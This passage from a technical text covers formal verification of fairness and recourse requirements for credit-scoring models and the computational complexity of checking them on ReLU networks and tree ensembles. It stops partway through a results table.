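This works for a fixed model, but two nearly equal scores can still lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

Somebody also has to choose d. Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator or civil rights organisation setting it and keeping it open to public debate, and they call justifying it one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. The choice matters because, as noted in the Duke slides, every classifier is fair under some d. de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, mentions asking people how similar they find pairs of individuals and learning d from the answers. But *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) warns that the right d will often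 not be a simple function of the features a model receives, in which case nobody could write it into a query exactly.

### Why a tolerance alone fails

Researchers who check neural networks usually keep the fixed classifier and add a tolerance ε to requirement B. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, give the definition that earlier work used:

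∀x, x′: (x and x′ differ in the protected attribute, and their other features differ by at most ε) ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

This extension rules out nearly every useful model. For example, a rule that approves incomes of at least 60 rejects an applicant in group 0 with an income of 59.9 and approves one in group 1 with an income of 60. With a tolerance of 0.1, this pair is a counterexample, even though the rule ignores group.

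The same happens to any model whose decision depends on a continuous feature. To prove it for income, suppose a model satisfies the requirement with a tolerance of 1 (thousand), and take two applicants in group 0 with no defaults and incomes of 30 and 90. They are connected by a chain of applicants, all without defaults:

1. The chain starts with income 30, group 0.
2. The next applicant has income 31 and is in group 1. The two differ in group and by 1 in income, so the model makes the same decision for both.
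3. The next has income 32 and is in group 0, and again the decision has to be the same.
4. After 60 such steps the chain reaches income 90. Since 60 is even, this applicant is in group 0.

Every neighbouring pair gets the same decision, so the first and last applicants do too. To end in group 1 instead, add a step that changes the group and leaves the income alone, since a difference of zero is within the tolerance. A smaller tolerance only makes the chain longer. The model therefore makes one decision for all applicants without defaults, whatever their income or group. ∎

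The decision can still depend on the number of defaults if the tolerance for that number is below 1, because neighbours in the chain must then have the same number of defaults. Athavale and colleagues write that only degenerate networks, which give every input the same label, can satisfy such a requirement. That is accurate when all the unprotected features are continuous. If some are categories or whole numbers, a model can make a separate decision for each combination of their values, and the earlier methods that Athavale and colleagues discuss relied on this.

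The proof also works only if every applicant in the chain is an allowed input. If background knowledge excluded all incomes between 50 and 55, a chain with steps of 1 could not cross the gap. Dwork and colleagues state their requirement for real individuals rather than all possible records, which leaves some gaps of this kind. But a large lender's applicants have few gaps in income, so limiting the requirement to real individuals does little to avoid the proof's conclusion.

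### Adding a confidence threshold

Athavale and colleagues solve the problem with a second number, a confidence threshold κ:

∀x, x′: (cond(x, x′, ε) and conf(f(x)) > κ) ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

In this formula, f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, class(f(x)) is the class with the highest probability, and conf(f(x)), the confidence, is that highest probability. The probabilities come from softmax, a final step that turns a network's output scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. As before, cond(x, x′, ε) means that the two people differ in the protected attribute and are within the tolerance on everything else.

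The confidence threshold κ lets the decision change near the decision boundary, because the requirement does not apply to two neighbours if neither has a confidence above κ. Suppose a model's approval probability is 1/(1 + e^(−(income − 60)/10)). It is 50% at an income of 60, about 62% at 65 and about 90% at 82. With κ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 5, the condition covers only applicants with incomes below 38 or above 82. Everyone within 5 of them gets the same decision as they do, so the requirement holds. It would hold for any κ down to about 0.62. Athavale and colleagues use a binary search to find the lowest such κ for a given network.

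However, the requirement does not check decisions for incomes between 38 and 82. Suppose the lender shifts the curve for group 1 by 5, so its members need an income of only 55. The requirement still holds with the same κ and tolerance, yet group alone decides the outcome for everyone with an income between 55 and 60. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, defend the threshold by arguing that real systems often exclude low-confidence outputs from decision-making. If a lender passes those cases to a loan officer, somebody has to check the officer's decisions separately. If the lender uses the model's decision anyway, the requirement leaves out the people for whom a small bias matters most.

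The model's confidence also need not reflect how often the model is right. A developer could divide all the scores by 100 before the softmax step without changing any decision, but all confidences in this example would then fall below 54%. With κ = 0.9, the requirement would hold vacuously. A "holds" verdict therefore means little unless we know how many applicants exceed κ.

Zhao and colleagues apply the definition to tree ensembles, whose confidence can jump at a boundary. For boosted trees, they compute the probability of approval from the sum as 1/(1 + e^(−sum)). In the loan model, an applicant in group 1 with an income of 60 and no defaults has a sum of 4, which the same formula converts to a confidence of 98.2%. An applicant in group 0 with an income of 59 and no defaults has a sum of −0.5, so the model declines. With an income tolerance of 1, this pair violates the requirement for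 every κ below 0.982. No applicant has a higher confidence, so for any larger κ the requirement holds only vacuously.

The two papers also differ in how they handle more than one protected attribute. Athavale and colleagues' formula applies only to pairs of people who differ in all of the protected attributes, so if race and sex are both protected, it doesn't cover a white man and a black man. Zhao and colleagues require a difference in at least one, which covers that pair.

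### Recourse

People whom a model has turned down often want to know what they could do to get a different decision. A recourse requirement guarantees that there is something:

∀x: f(x) = decline ⇒ there is an x′ in R(x) with f(x′) = approve

R(x) is the set of records that person x could reach through changes they are able to make. A welfare agency might require that everyone it refuses for missing documents can get approval by supplying them. In the loan model, R(x) might allow an income up to 20 higher, but no change of group and no removal of past defaults. The model declines an applicant in group 0 with an income of 45 and no defaults, but this person has recourse because an income of 60 is enough for approval. An applicant with one default has no recourse because the model declines everyone with a default.

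This formula is harder to turn into a query than the earlier ones because it has "there is" inside "for every". A counterexample is a declined person for whom every reachable record is also declined, and VNN-LIB cannot state this condition directly. If R(x) contains only a few options, the query can include one copy of the model for each option. The query is simpler if the model is monotonic in income, meaning that more income never lowers the score. The largest possible raise is then the best option, so the solver only has to look for an applicant whom the model would still decline with 20 more in income.

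Somebody has to define R(x), and the model contains no information about what people can change. A raise of 20,000 may be realistic for one applicant and impossible for another with the same record.

### Why equal approval rates are a different kind of statement

The best-known group requirement, demographic parity, demands equal approval rates:

Pr[f(X) = approve | group 0] = Pr[f(X) = approve | group 1]

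In this formula X is a person drawn at random from a population. An if-then requirement depends only on the model and on which inputs are allowed, but parity also depends on how common each kind of person is. The rule "approve if income is at least 60" shows the difference when a lender uses it in two towns:

| Town | Group 0 with income of 60 or more | Group 1 with income of 60 or more | Equal approval rates? |
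|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | yes |
| Second | 30% | 60% | no |

The function is identical in both towns. No applicant or pair of applicants could be a counterexample to group parity, because a single approval and a single refusal do not reveal a rate. The University of Pennsylvania's lecture slides *Fairness Verification* (2024) therefore use a "population model" that assigns probabilities to people, in addition to the model and the fairness definition. They also use a softer version of parity, in which the ratio of the two rates has to reach some minimum. In *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, Kawamoto (2019) wrote group parity as a logical formula, but in a logic whose statements concern probability distributions instead of single inputs. Checking parity therefore mostly involves measuring rates.

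Equal approval rates can also hide poor decisions. In an example from de Raaij, each of two groups has two qualified and two unqualified people. The classifier is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other, yet it approves half of each. Conversely, a classifier that makes no mistakes fails parity if half of one group and two thirds of the other are qualified. Equalized odds, another group requirement, compares only people with the same true qualification. Checking it still requires a population, as well as information about who would have repaid, which is not among the model's inputs.

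Similar treatment does not guarantee equal rates either. Dwork and colleagues proved that their requirement implies parity between two groups only if the groups as a whole are close to each other under d.

### A legal rule as a formula

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) contains the detailed rules. An amended version took effect on 21 July 2026. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a statistically sound credit scoring system may use age to predict repayment, provided that an elderly applicant's age "is not assigned a negative factor or value". The official commentary puts the limit at 62 and explains that lenders have to treat applicants of that age or older "at least as favorably" as younger ones. One way to write this is:

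∀x, x′: (age(x) ≥ 62, age(x′) < 62, and x and x′ agree on everything else) ⇒ s(x) ≥ s(x′)

Checking this requirement means searching for a pair with s(x) < s(x′), using two copies of the model. The requirement works in one direction only. A lender may favour older applicants, and it may score a 30-year-old differently from a 50-year-old. Treating age the way requirement B treats group would be stricter than the regulation.

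"Negative" is one of several words in the rule that need interpretation. It could mean below zero, below average or lower than somebody else's value. A scorecard that gives 10 points to people in their thirties and 5 to people in their seventies contains no negative numbers, but the commentary rules it out by requiring that elderly applicants get at least as many points as the most favoured younger age class. The formula follows that reading, since x′ can have any age below 62. On a scorecard that simply adds points for age to points for other features, the formula and the commentary are equivalent. In a tree ensemble, the effect of age can depend on income, so there may be no separate points for age. The formula then extends the commentary's requirement to a case the commentary does not discuss.

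"Favorably" could refer to the score, the decision or the interest rate. The formula uses the score. A weaker version would only require that if the model approves x′, it also approves x.

"Age" is difficult because other features change with it. The formula keeps years of employment and type of income fixed, so a model that did not use age but deducted points for pension income would pass. Another paragraph of the regulation partly closes this gap by forbidding lenders to discount income because it is a pension. That rule needs a separate formula, with two applicants who differ only in whether their income is a pension or a wage.

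The commentary also contains an exception that the formula omits. Some lenders use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. Because the second card covers a wide range of ages, the CFPB does not consider such a system to score age. Yet a 25-year-old could get a higher score than a 70-year-old with the same record, and a solver would report the pair as a counterexample. If a separate card covers a narrower range that includes the elderly, the lender must not assign a negative value to their age "as a class". That phrase may refer to an average over elderly applicants, in which case the rule would apply to a population.

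The requirement that a system be "demonstrably and statistically sound" concerns how the lender built and tested it, so no formula about f can express it. The requirement still matters because lenders face tighter limits on using age in systems that don't meet it. A proof of the formula shows that the model complies with one reasonable reading of the age rule, provided that somebody has separately established that the system is sound in this sense.

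### Proxies and people who may not exist

Suppose the lender removes group from the loan model and adds the applicant's postcode. Requirement B now holds automatically, because the model no longer receives the protected attribute. But if nearly everyone in some postcodes belongs to group 1, the model can favour that group almost as effectively as before. A feature that stands in for another is called a proxy. Popoola and Sheppard give the American example of zip codes, which correlate with race because of segregation.

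They also object to changing the protected attribute alone. Changing an applicant's race but keeping the zip code may produce a combination that rarely or never occurs. As with other impossible inputs, this weakens counterexamples to B but not a proof of it. The proxy objection does apply to a proof, because a model can satisfy B for every pair and still disadvantage one group.

Regulation B bars lenders from considering race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, but under its amended commentary a neutral criterion counts as a forbidden proxy only if somebody designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on protected characteristics. Intention is not a property of f, so no solver can check for it. The earlier version also recognised an "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its results. In a complaint dated 27 May, four organisations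 asked a federal court to overturn the amendments (National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al*, 2026). According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments are scheduled until 12 January 2027.

One reply to both objections is to define fairness in causal terms. Popoola and Sheppard attribute the main definition, counterfactual fairness, to Kusner and colleagues (2017). It requires that the prediction stay the same when one changes the protected attribute in a causal model, along with everything the attribute influences. In the simplest case, where the causal model leaves nothing to chance, this is a pair requirement:

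∀x: f(x) = f(c(x))

Here c(x) is the record that person x would have had in the other group. Suppose discrimination by employers adds 10 to the income of everyone in group 1, so that income = u + 10 × group, where u is everything else that affects income. An applicant in group 0 with an income of 55 has u = 55, and would have an income of 65 in group 1. The rule "approve if income is at least 60" declines the first record and approves the second, so it is not counterfactually fair, even though it never uses group. In general, c(x) is uncertain, so the definition compares probabilities.

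The drawback is that someone has to supply the causal model, and Popoola and Sheppard note that accurate ones are difficult to build. The verdict depends on this model. If the income gap had a cause other than group, c(x) would keep the income at 55 and the same rule would pass. Two experts who disagree about the labour market would then disagree about whether the classifier is fair, and the solver could not show which of them is right.

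Popoola and Sheppard use matching instead of causal models. For each applicant, they find a person in the other group who had the same repayment outcome and is closest in income, credit score and other financial features. Because both people are real, their postcodes and other features can differ in realistic ways. But matching covers only people in the data, so it can't support a claim about every input. It also relies on repayment records, which exist only for applicants who got a loan.

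A lender can also restrict the proxies themselves. Popoola and Sheppard leave home address, educational institution and certain occupations out of the features on which they compare people. In Bollig's formula this means removing them from K:

∀x, x′: (x and x′ have the same income and defaults) ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Group and postcode can now change together, so the requirement also covers realistic pairs, and it needs no causal model. But the lender loses any legitimate information the postcode carried, such as about the value of a house that secures the loan. It is also unclear which other features K should exclude. Income differs between groups too, and if K excluded every feature that correlates with a protected attribute, there might be little left to base a decision on.

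### Requirements that contradict each other

Two requirements can each be reasonable and still leave no model that satisfies both. A bank might adopt these:

**D.** The model declines every applicant who has a past default.

**E.** Every applicant whom the model declines could get approval by raising their income.

D requires the model to decline an applicant with one default at any income, because a higher income doesn't remove the default from their record. E requires that the model would approve the same applicant at some higher income. No model can meet both requirements, however it is trained. The bank could limit E to applicants without defaults, or let defaults expire after some years and count waiting as a change within the applicant's power.

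Other conflicts appear only when several requirements are combined. Among applicants with the same number of defaults, requirement B makes the decision independent of group, so it can depend only on income. In the causal model where group 1 earns 10 more, counterfactual fairness requires the same decision for an income of 55 in group 0 and 65 in group 1. Together, these two requirements force the same decision at 55, 65, 75 and so on. If the model must also be monotonic in income, the decision at 60 must match the decision at 55 and 65, and the same applies to all other incomes. A model can therefore satisfy all three requirements only if it ignores income.

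A lender that wants income to count has to give up either requirement B or counterfactual fairness. If it gives up requirement B, it could subtract 10 from the incomes of group 1, but it would then openly use the protected attribute, which Regulation B forbids for race and sex. If it gives up counterfactual fairness, the effects of employers' discrimination carry over into its lending.

Group requirements conflict with individual ones in a similar way. De Raaij considers a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying, a rule that seems to treat individuals equally. These chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in the first group and from 50% to 100% in the second. Among people who would have repaid, the bank turns away about 56% in the first group and 42% in the second, so the rule fails equalized odds.

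A bank can look for some contradictions before it trains a model. If one requirement guarantees approval and another guarantees refusal, a solver can check whether any applicant could meet both conditions. This check is not enough for pair requirements, whose effects can pass through a chain of applicants, as in the income example. A more general method works when the input space is small. With incomes in whole thousands, the loan model has 2,412 possible inputs. The bank can treat the decision for each input as a yes-or-no unknown, write the requirements as constraints on these unknowns, and use a solver to check whether any assignment satisfies them all. The bank should also require at least one yes and one no, since otherwise the solver may return a model that makes the same decision for everyone.

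## Which queries can be answered, and at what cost

The loan model has only 2,412 possible inputs, so a lender can check it by running it on every one. A model with 40 yes-or-no features has about a trillion inputs, and a model that accepts any real number as income has infinitely many. Checking a requirement on such a model requires a method that uses the model's internal structure. No general method exists for some kinds of model, and the methods for others can take impractically long.

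### Why queries about ReLU networks always have a findable answer

A class of queries is decidable if some procedure gives the right answer to each of them after finitely many steps. Bollig translates ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic to show that queries about them are decidable. Formulas in this logic compare sums of real-valued variables, each multiplied by a fixed number, and combine the comparisons with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for every".

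A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs y, which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights a and a constant b, one unit becomes a formula with two cases:

```
z = b + a1·x1 + … + am·xm
and [ (z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z) ]
```

The weights are fixed numbers, so a unit's formula never multiplies two unknowns. The formula for a whole network joins the formulas of all its units with "and", and is only modestly longer than the network's description.

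For applicants with whole-number incomes and defaults, a network with four ReLU units computes the same sums as the loan model:

```
u1 = ReLU(income − 59)
u2 = ReLU(income − 60)
u3 = ReLU(1 − defaults)
u4 = ReLU(group − defaults)
sum = −3 + 3·u1 − 3·u2 + 2.5·u3 + 1.5·u4
```

The difference u1 − u2 is 0 for incomes up to 59 and 1 from 60 onwards, which reproduces the jump in tree 1. Each unit is in one of its two cases, so there are 16 combinations. Within a combination, the query is a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard technique, either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that there are none. Checking all 16 combinations therefore always answers the query.

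This method works only for queries that ask whether some input exists. Recourse requirements also have a "there is" inside a "for every", and for these Bollig uses a more general procedure. It writes each real number as an infinite string of binary digits and builds an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, that reads the digits of all the variables in parallel. To check an addition, the automaton only has to remember the carry. The logical connectives become operations on automata, and the last step is to check whether the final automaton accepts any string. The procedure also handles formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of defaults.

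The argument relies on ReLU units being piecewise linear. Other networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), inside their layers. Bollig shows that if networks may use ReLU, sigmoid and two similar functions, the question of decidability is equivalent to an open problem of Tarski's about arithmetic with exponentials. A sigmoid at the end of a ReLU classifier does not cause this problem, because it gives a probability above 50% exactly when the score is above 0.

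### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence of any length, such as a borrower's monthly repayment record, and updates a list of internal numbers after each step. One of the simplest questions about it is whether any sequence gets a score of exactly one half. Bollig proves that no procedure can answer this for all recurrent networks, even if each entry is one of a few symbols, such as "paid" or "late". The same holds for whether any sequence scores at least one half, or more than one half, which is the kind of comparison a classifier uses to decide.

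The proof starts from a version of Post's correspondence problem. Given two code tables that each replace every letter with a string of 0s and 1s, the problem is to decide whether some word comes out the same under both. No algorithm solves this for all pairs of tables, because there is no general rule for when to stop looking for a longer word. From the two tables one can build a machine that moves between states at random as it reads letters and ends in a final state with probability one half exactly when the word is a solution. A recurrent network can track this machine's probabilities, so a procedure that worked for all recurrent networks would also solve Post's problem.

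The undecidability result depends on the history having unlimited length. If the lender considers at most 120 months of history, the network is equivalent to a feed-forward network with 120 copies of its layer, and queries about it are decidable.

### NP-completeness

Checking every combination of cases can answer any query about a ReLU network, but the number of combinations doubles with each unit. A network with 300 units has 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. A better method would take polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, such as its square or cube.

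A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For ReLU networks, the problem of whether a requirement has a counterexample belongs to NP. The evidence is a list of which case each unit is in, and a computer can check the rest with linear programming. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve all of NP, including many problems in scheduling and packing. Most computer scientists assume that no such method exists, and Arenas and colleagues rely on assumptions of this kind in their 2026 paper on ExplAIner.

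To show that the counterexample problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, it is enough to translate one known NP-complete problem into it. Bollig uses 3SAT. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses such as "X1 or X2 or not X3", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The translation has three parts:

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "X1 or X2 or X3" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise. For "not X1", the network uses 1 − x1 in place of x1.
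2. The network adds up these values. With k clauses, the total is k exactly when all the clauses are true.
3. Inputs can be any real number, so the network has an extra output for each one: ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5. This is 0 only if x is 0 or 1.

The query is whether some input gives a total of k and 0 on all the extra outputs. It is satisfiable exactly when the 3SAT clauses are, so a solver that answered all such queries in polynomial time would also solve 3SAT in polynomial time. The query puts no condition on the inputs. The difficulty comes entirely from the network, so a lender can't always avoid it by keeping the requirement simple.

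NP-completeness also explains why a "holds" verdict can be much harder to check than a counterexample. Deciding whether a requirement holds is coNP-complete, which means it is an NP-complete problem with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped. Under the usual assumptions, some true requirements have no short proof, so an auditor may have to check a very long proof or repeat the search.

The difficulty disappears if the model has no ReLU units and only adds up weighted inputs, as a traditional credit scorecard does. Bollig notes that a query that joins its inequalities with "and" is then a single linear programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

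### Tree ensembles

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) credits Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) with the result that checking tree ensembles is also NP-complete. Each leaf (an end point of a tree) covers a box in the input space, defined by the answers on the path to that leaf. An applicant reaches one leaf in every tree, so the model's sum depends only on this combination of leaves. A combination is possible if its boxes overlap, which is easy to check. Finding the right combination is hard. An ensemble of 100 trees with eight leaves each has 8^100 combinations, although many of them are impossible.

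The translation from 3SAT is even shorter than for networks. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables and outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. If the model approves when the sum of the trees' outputs reaches the number of clauses, then "the model declines everybody" is false exactly when some assignment makes all the clauses true. So even this requirement, which has no condition, is hard to check in general.

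Requirements on pairs of inputs, such as B, are no easier to check. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether an ensemble ever treats two inputs differently when they differ only in chosen sensitive features. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP.

### One pass over a single decision tree

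A single decision tree is much easier to check. The loan model is small enough to rewrite as one tree with four leaves:

| Leaf | Applicants who reach it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one or more defaults | decline |
| 2 | no defaults, income at least 60 | approve |
| 3 | no defaults, income below 60, group 1 | approve |
| 4 | no defaults, income below 60, group 0 | decline |

In FOIL's notation, requirement A is AllPos(1, 0, ⊥): income at least 60, no defaults, either group. To check it, one goes through the leaves, skips those that contradict the description, and looks for one that declines:

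1. Leaf 1 requires a default, which contradicts the description, so skip it.
2. Leaf 2 fits the description and approves.
3. Leaves 3 and 4 require an income below 60, so skip both.

No matching leaf outputs "decline", which proves that A holds because every applicant reaches exactly one leaf. A stronger requirement is that the model approve everyone without defaults, and its description is (⊥, 0, ⊥). Leaf 4 now matches and outputs "decline", so any applicant who reaches it is a counterexample, such as one in group 0 with an income of 45 and no defaults.

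The work grows with the number of leaves times the number of questions on each path. Checking a pair requirement means comparing each approving leaf with each declining leaf, which takes at most 250,000 comparisons for a tree with 1,000 leaves. In the loan model, leaves 3 and 4 give opposite decisions and differ only in group, so requirement B is false.

Rewriting an ensemble as a single tree does not generally make checking faster, because the single tree may need a leaf for every possible combination of leaves in the ensemble. But a lender that trains a single tree from the start knows it can check every requirement of these two kinds quickly.

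### Hard questions about easy models

Some queries are hard to answer even when the model is a single decision tree. In 2021, Arenas and colleagues proved that FOIL queries take polynomial time on decision trees if they use only "there is" or only "for every", but that some queries mixing the two are NP-hard. Their example is whether some applicant who fits a description is approved and would still be approved no matter which one feature changed.

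The proof again uses 3SAT. It builds a tree that first checks a row of switches, one per clause. If all the switches are on, the result is approval. If one is off, the tree checks the corresponding clause, and the result is approval only if that clause is true. The description sets all the switches to on and leaves the 3SAT variables blank. Turning off a single switch then tests a single clause, so the result stays an approval under every one-feature change exactly when all the clauses are true.

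Longer alternations can make the problem harder still. Computer scientists sort such problems into the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. NP, the first level, contains questions of the form "is there an x such that …", the second contains "is there an x such that for every y …", and each further alternation adds a level. In their 2026 paper, Arenas and colleagues prove that for every level there is a fixed FOIL formula that is at least as hard to evaluate over decision trees as any problem on that level. Under the usual assumptions, some FOIL queries would therefore take more than polynomial time even if a computer could call a SAT solver and get each answer instantly. (A SAT solver is a solver for formulas whose variables are all yes-or-no.)

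The same paper proves that FOIL cannot pick out the explanation with the fewest facts, called a minimum abductive explanation. The proof uses two models, each of which approves anyone who has all the features in a first group or all those in a second group. In the first model the groups are the same size, and in the other the second group has one more feature. For an applicant with every feature, the second group is a minimum explanation only in the first model.

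The proof treats each nested "there is" or "for every" in a formula as a move in a game. One player picks a partial description in either model, and the other must pick one in the other model that relates in the same way to the descriptions already chosen. If the groups are large enough, the second player can do this for as many moves as the formula has nested quantifiers. The formula then gives the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them.

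ExplAIner can express minimum explanations, and its restrictions on "for every" also limit how much computation its queries need. If AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time, as they do for decision trees, a computer can evaluate any ExplAIner query with a number of SAT solver calls that depends on the query but not on the size of the tree.

For example, suppose the loan model approves an applicant in group 1 with an income of 80 and no defaults, and the lender wants to check that "no defaults and group 1" is a minimum explanation. A pass over the leaves confirms that these two facts are enough. One call to the solver then checks whether fewer of the applicant's facts would also be enough. None of the three facts guarantees approval alone, so the explanation is a minimum. To find a minimum explanation rather than check a given one, Arenas and colleagues define a further language, Opt-FOIL,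 for which the number of solver calls can grow with the model, but only polynomially.

Each call can be an NP-complete problem, so the running time is not fixed even when the number of calls is. The guarantee also does not extend to tree ensembles or ReLU networks in general. For an ensemble, checking whether the model declines everybody is the query AllNeg with every feature left blank, and the translation from 3SAT shows that even this query is hard.

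### Counting counterexamples

A lender may also want to know how many applicants violate a requirement. Counting them is at least as hard as checking whether any do, since a count above zero shows that a counterexample exists. It is usually harder, because a solver can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a count has to include every counterexample exactly once.

Overlap is one reason counting is difficult. Suppose a model wrongly approves anyone who meets at least one of 40 conditions, each a short list of yes-or-no features. Finding one wrongly approved applicant is easy, because anyone who meets the first condition is an example. But adding up the number of people who meet each condition counts some people several times. The textbook correction subtracts the count for each pair of conditions, adds back the count for each set of three, and so on, which takes about a trillion terms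 for 40 conditions.

Each applicant reaches only one leaf of a single tree, so one can count the counterexamples in each leaf and add the counts. In the loan model, the requirement to approve everyone without defaults has 60 counterexamples, all in leaf 4, one for each whole-thousand income from 0 to 59. A large ensemble usually has no comparably short list of non-overlapping boxes. If its inputs are all yes-or-no, the ensemble built from 3SAT approves exactly one input for each assignment that makes all the clauses true, so counting its approvals also counts those assignments.

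Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is the standard hard problem in #P, a class of problems whose answers are counts instead of yes or no. Naik and colleagues note that the gap between NP and #P also appears in practice, since SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, while tools that count solutions are limited to much smaller ones.

### What the worst case leaves open

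All these hardness results concern the worst case. NP-completeness means that, under the usual assumptions, every correct method takes more than polynomial time on some models. A particular credit model may not be one of them, since credit models aren't trained to encode 3SAT problems. But a lender can't rely on a quick answer, and may have to run the solver to find out how long it takes.

Checking a requirement can also take far less work than checking every combination. The four-unit network has 16 combinations, but A's condition leaves only one formula to check. With an income of at least 60 and no defaults, the weighted sums inside all four units are zero or positive, so each unit passes its sum on. The model's sum is then 2.5 + 1.5 × group, which is always positive. A narrow condition tends to fix the behavior of many units in a network and rule out many leaves in an ensemble.

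A solver may not need the exact answer to the search problem either. The search method of Devos and colleagues keeps an upper and a lower limit on the highest sum an ensemble can reach, and tightens both as it runs. If the requirement is that the model decline certain applicants, the search can stop as soon as the upper limit is 0 or less. For loan applicants with a default, this happens before the search has tried any combinations, because the highest values they can get from the two trees add up to 0. The search can also stop if the lower limit rises above 0, because it has then found an applicant whom the model wrongly approves.

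## Proofs and counterexamples from solvers

The loan model has one tree with two leaves and one with three, so an applicant can reach six combinations of leaves. Rewriting the model as a single tree already showed whether requirements A and B hold, and listing the sum for each combination shows the same thing directly. Solvers for larger models have to determine whether a requirement holds without listing every combination.

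### The loan model by hand

| | Income | Defaults | Group | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 60 | none | 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | approve |
| 2 | at least 60 | none | 0 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | approve |
| 3 | at least 60 | one or more | either | 2 − 2 = 0 | decline |
| 4 | below 60 | none | 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | approve |
| 5 | below 60 | none | 0 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | decline |
| 6 | below 60 | one or more | either | −1 − 2 = −3 | decline |

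Requirement A covers rows 1 and 2. Their sums, 4 and 2.5, are both above 0, so A holds. ∎

For requirement B, nine pairs combine an approving row with a declining one, and only the pair of rows 4 and 5 matches in income and defaults. An applicant with an income of 50 and no defaults gets a sum of 1 in group 1 and −0.5 in group 0, which is a counterexample to B.

The table also shows that group changes the decision only for applicants without defaults who earn less than 60. The lender could fix this by raising the +0.5 in tree 2 to 1.5, which would approve both applicants in the counterexample, or by lowering the +2 for group 1 to 0.5, which would decline both. B would hold after either change, but the lender would have to check A again. The counterexample does not show which of the two applicants got the wrong decision.

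### Pruning and splitting larger ensembles

Larger ensembles have too many combinations of leaves to list, so the method of Devos and colleagues removes leaves before it calls the solver. If a requirement concerns men aged 32 or older, the method cuts off any branch for people under 23, because nobody the requirement covers can take it. For requirement A, one leaf remains in tree 1 and two remain in tree 2. In one experiment on an ensemble that recognizes handwritten digits, where each pixel could change only slightly, pruning removed on average 80% of about 5,000 leaves.

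If the solver runs out of time without an answer, the method splits the input space in two at one of the thresholds in the trees. It picks the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable, prunes both halves and starts again on each. A counterexample in either half refutes the requirement, but proving the requirement means proving it for both halves.

Pruning helps less with pair requirements. The condition of B only compares the two applicants, so it doesn't rule out any branch in either copy of the model. Splitting still works because the applicants have the same income, so a split on income narrows both copies at once. This matches the experiments, where one question was whether adding a single word to a video's title or description could change its predicted number of views a hundredfold. Only pruning and splitting together answered all 50 versions of this question within the time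 limit.

Devos and colleagues also tested how sex affects the predictions of an ensemble of 30 trees. They had trained it on Adult, a set of US census records often used in fairness research, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They looked for two people who differ only in sex, where the predicted probability of a low income is at least p for one and at most 1 − p for the other. The solver found such pairs fairly easily for p up to 0.8, proved that there are none for p above 0.85, and gave no answer within 20 minutes for values in between. The model therefore violates a requirement like B, but changing only a person's sex never moves the probability from above 85% to below 15%.

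In later work, Devos and colleagues replaced the general solver with VERITAS, the search program that narrows down an ensemble's highest possible sum from above and below. It builds combinations one tree at a time:

1. For each partial combination, add up the leaves chosen so far.
2. For every remaining tree, add the highest leaf that is still compatible with them. No way of completing the combination can exceed this total.
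3. Extend the partial combination with the highest total, and repeat.

The first complete combination to reach the top of the list has the highest possible sum. If time runs out before then, the total at the top is still an upper limit for every input. To get a lower limit as well, the search gives less weight to the estimate in step 2, so it reaches complete combinations sooner. Each complete combination corresponds to inputs that anyone can run the model on.

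Devos and colleagues generated 2,160 random questions for each of four data sets, about ensembles of 25 to 500 trees, and allowed 30 seconds per question. VERITAS found the exact maximum three to five times as often as MERGE, the best earlier method. When it didn't find the exact maximum, its upper and lower limits were often close enough to be useful.

For pairs, VERITAS maximises the difference between two sums. A maximum of 0 would prove B, but a larger maximum does not refute it, because the model may still make the same decision for both applicants. In the loan model, the largest difference between two applicants who differ only in group is 1.5, which occurs at an income of 50 and also at 80. At 80 the sums are 4 and 2.5, and the model approves both applicants.

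How long a check takes also depends on how the developer trained the trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, went through every possible combination of paths in ensembles that predict collisions between two vehicles. They checked whether small changes to the inputs of each test case could alter the prediction. All the ensembles below have 25 trees:

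| Ensemble | Accuracy | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 5 | 93.8% | 2 seconds |
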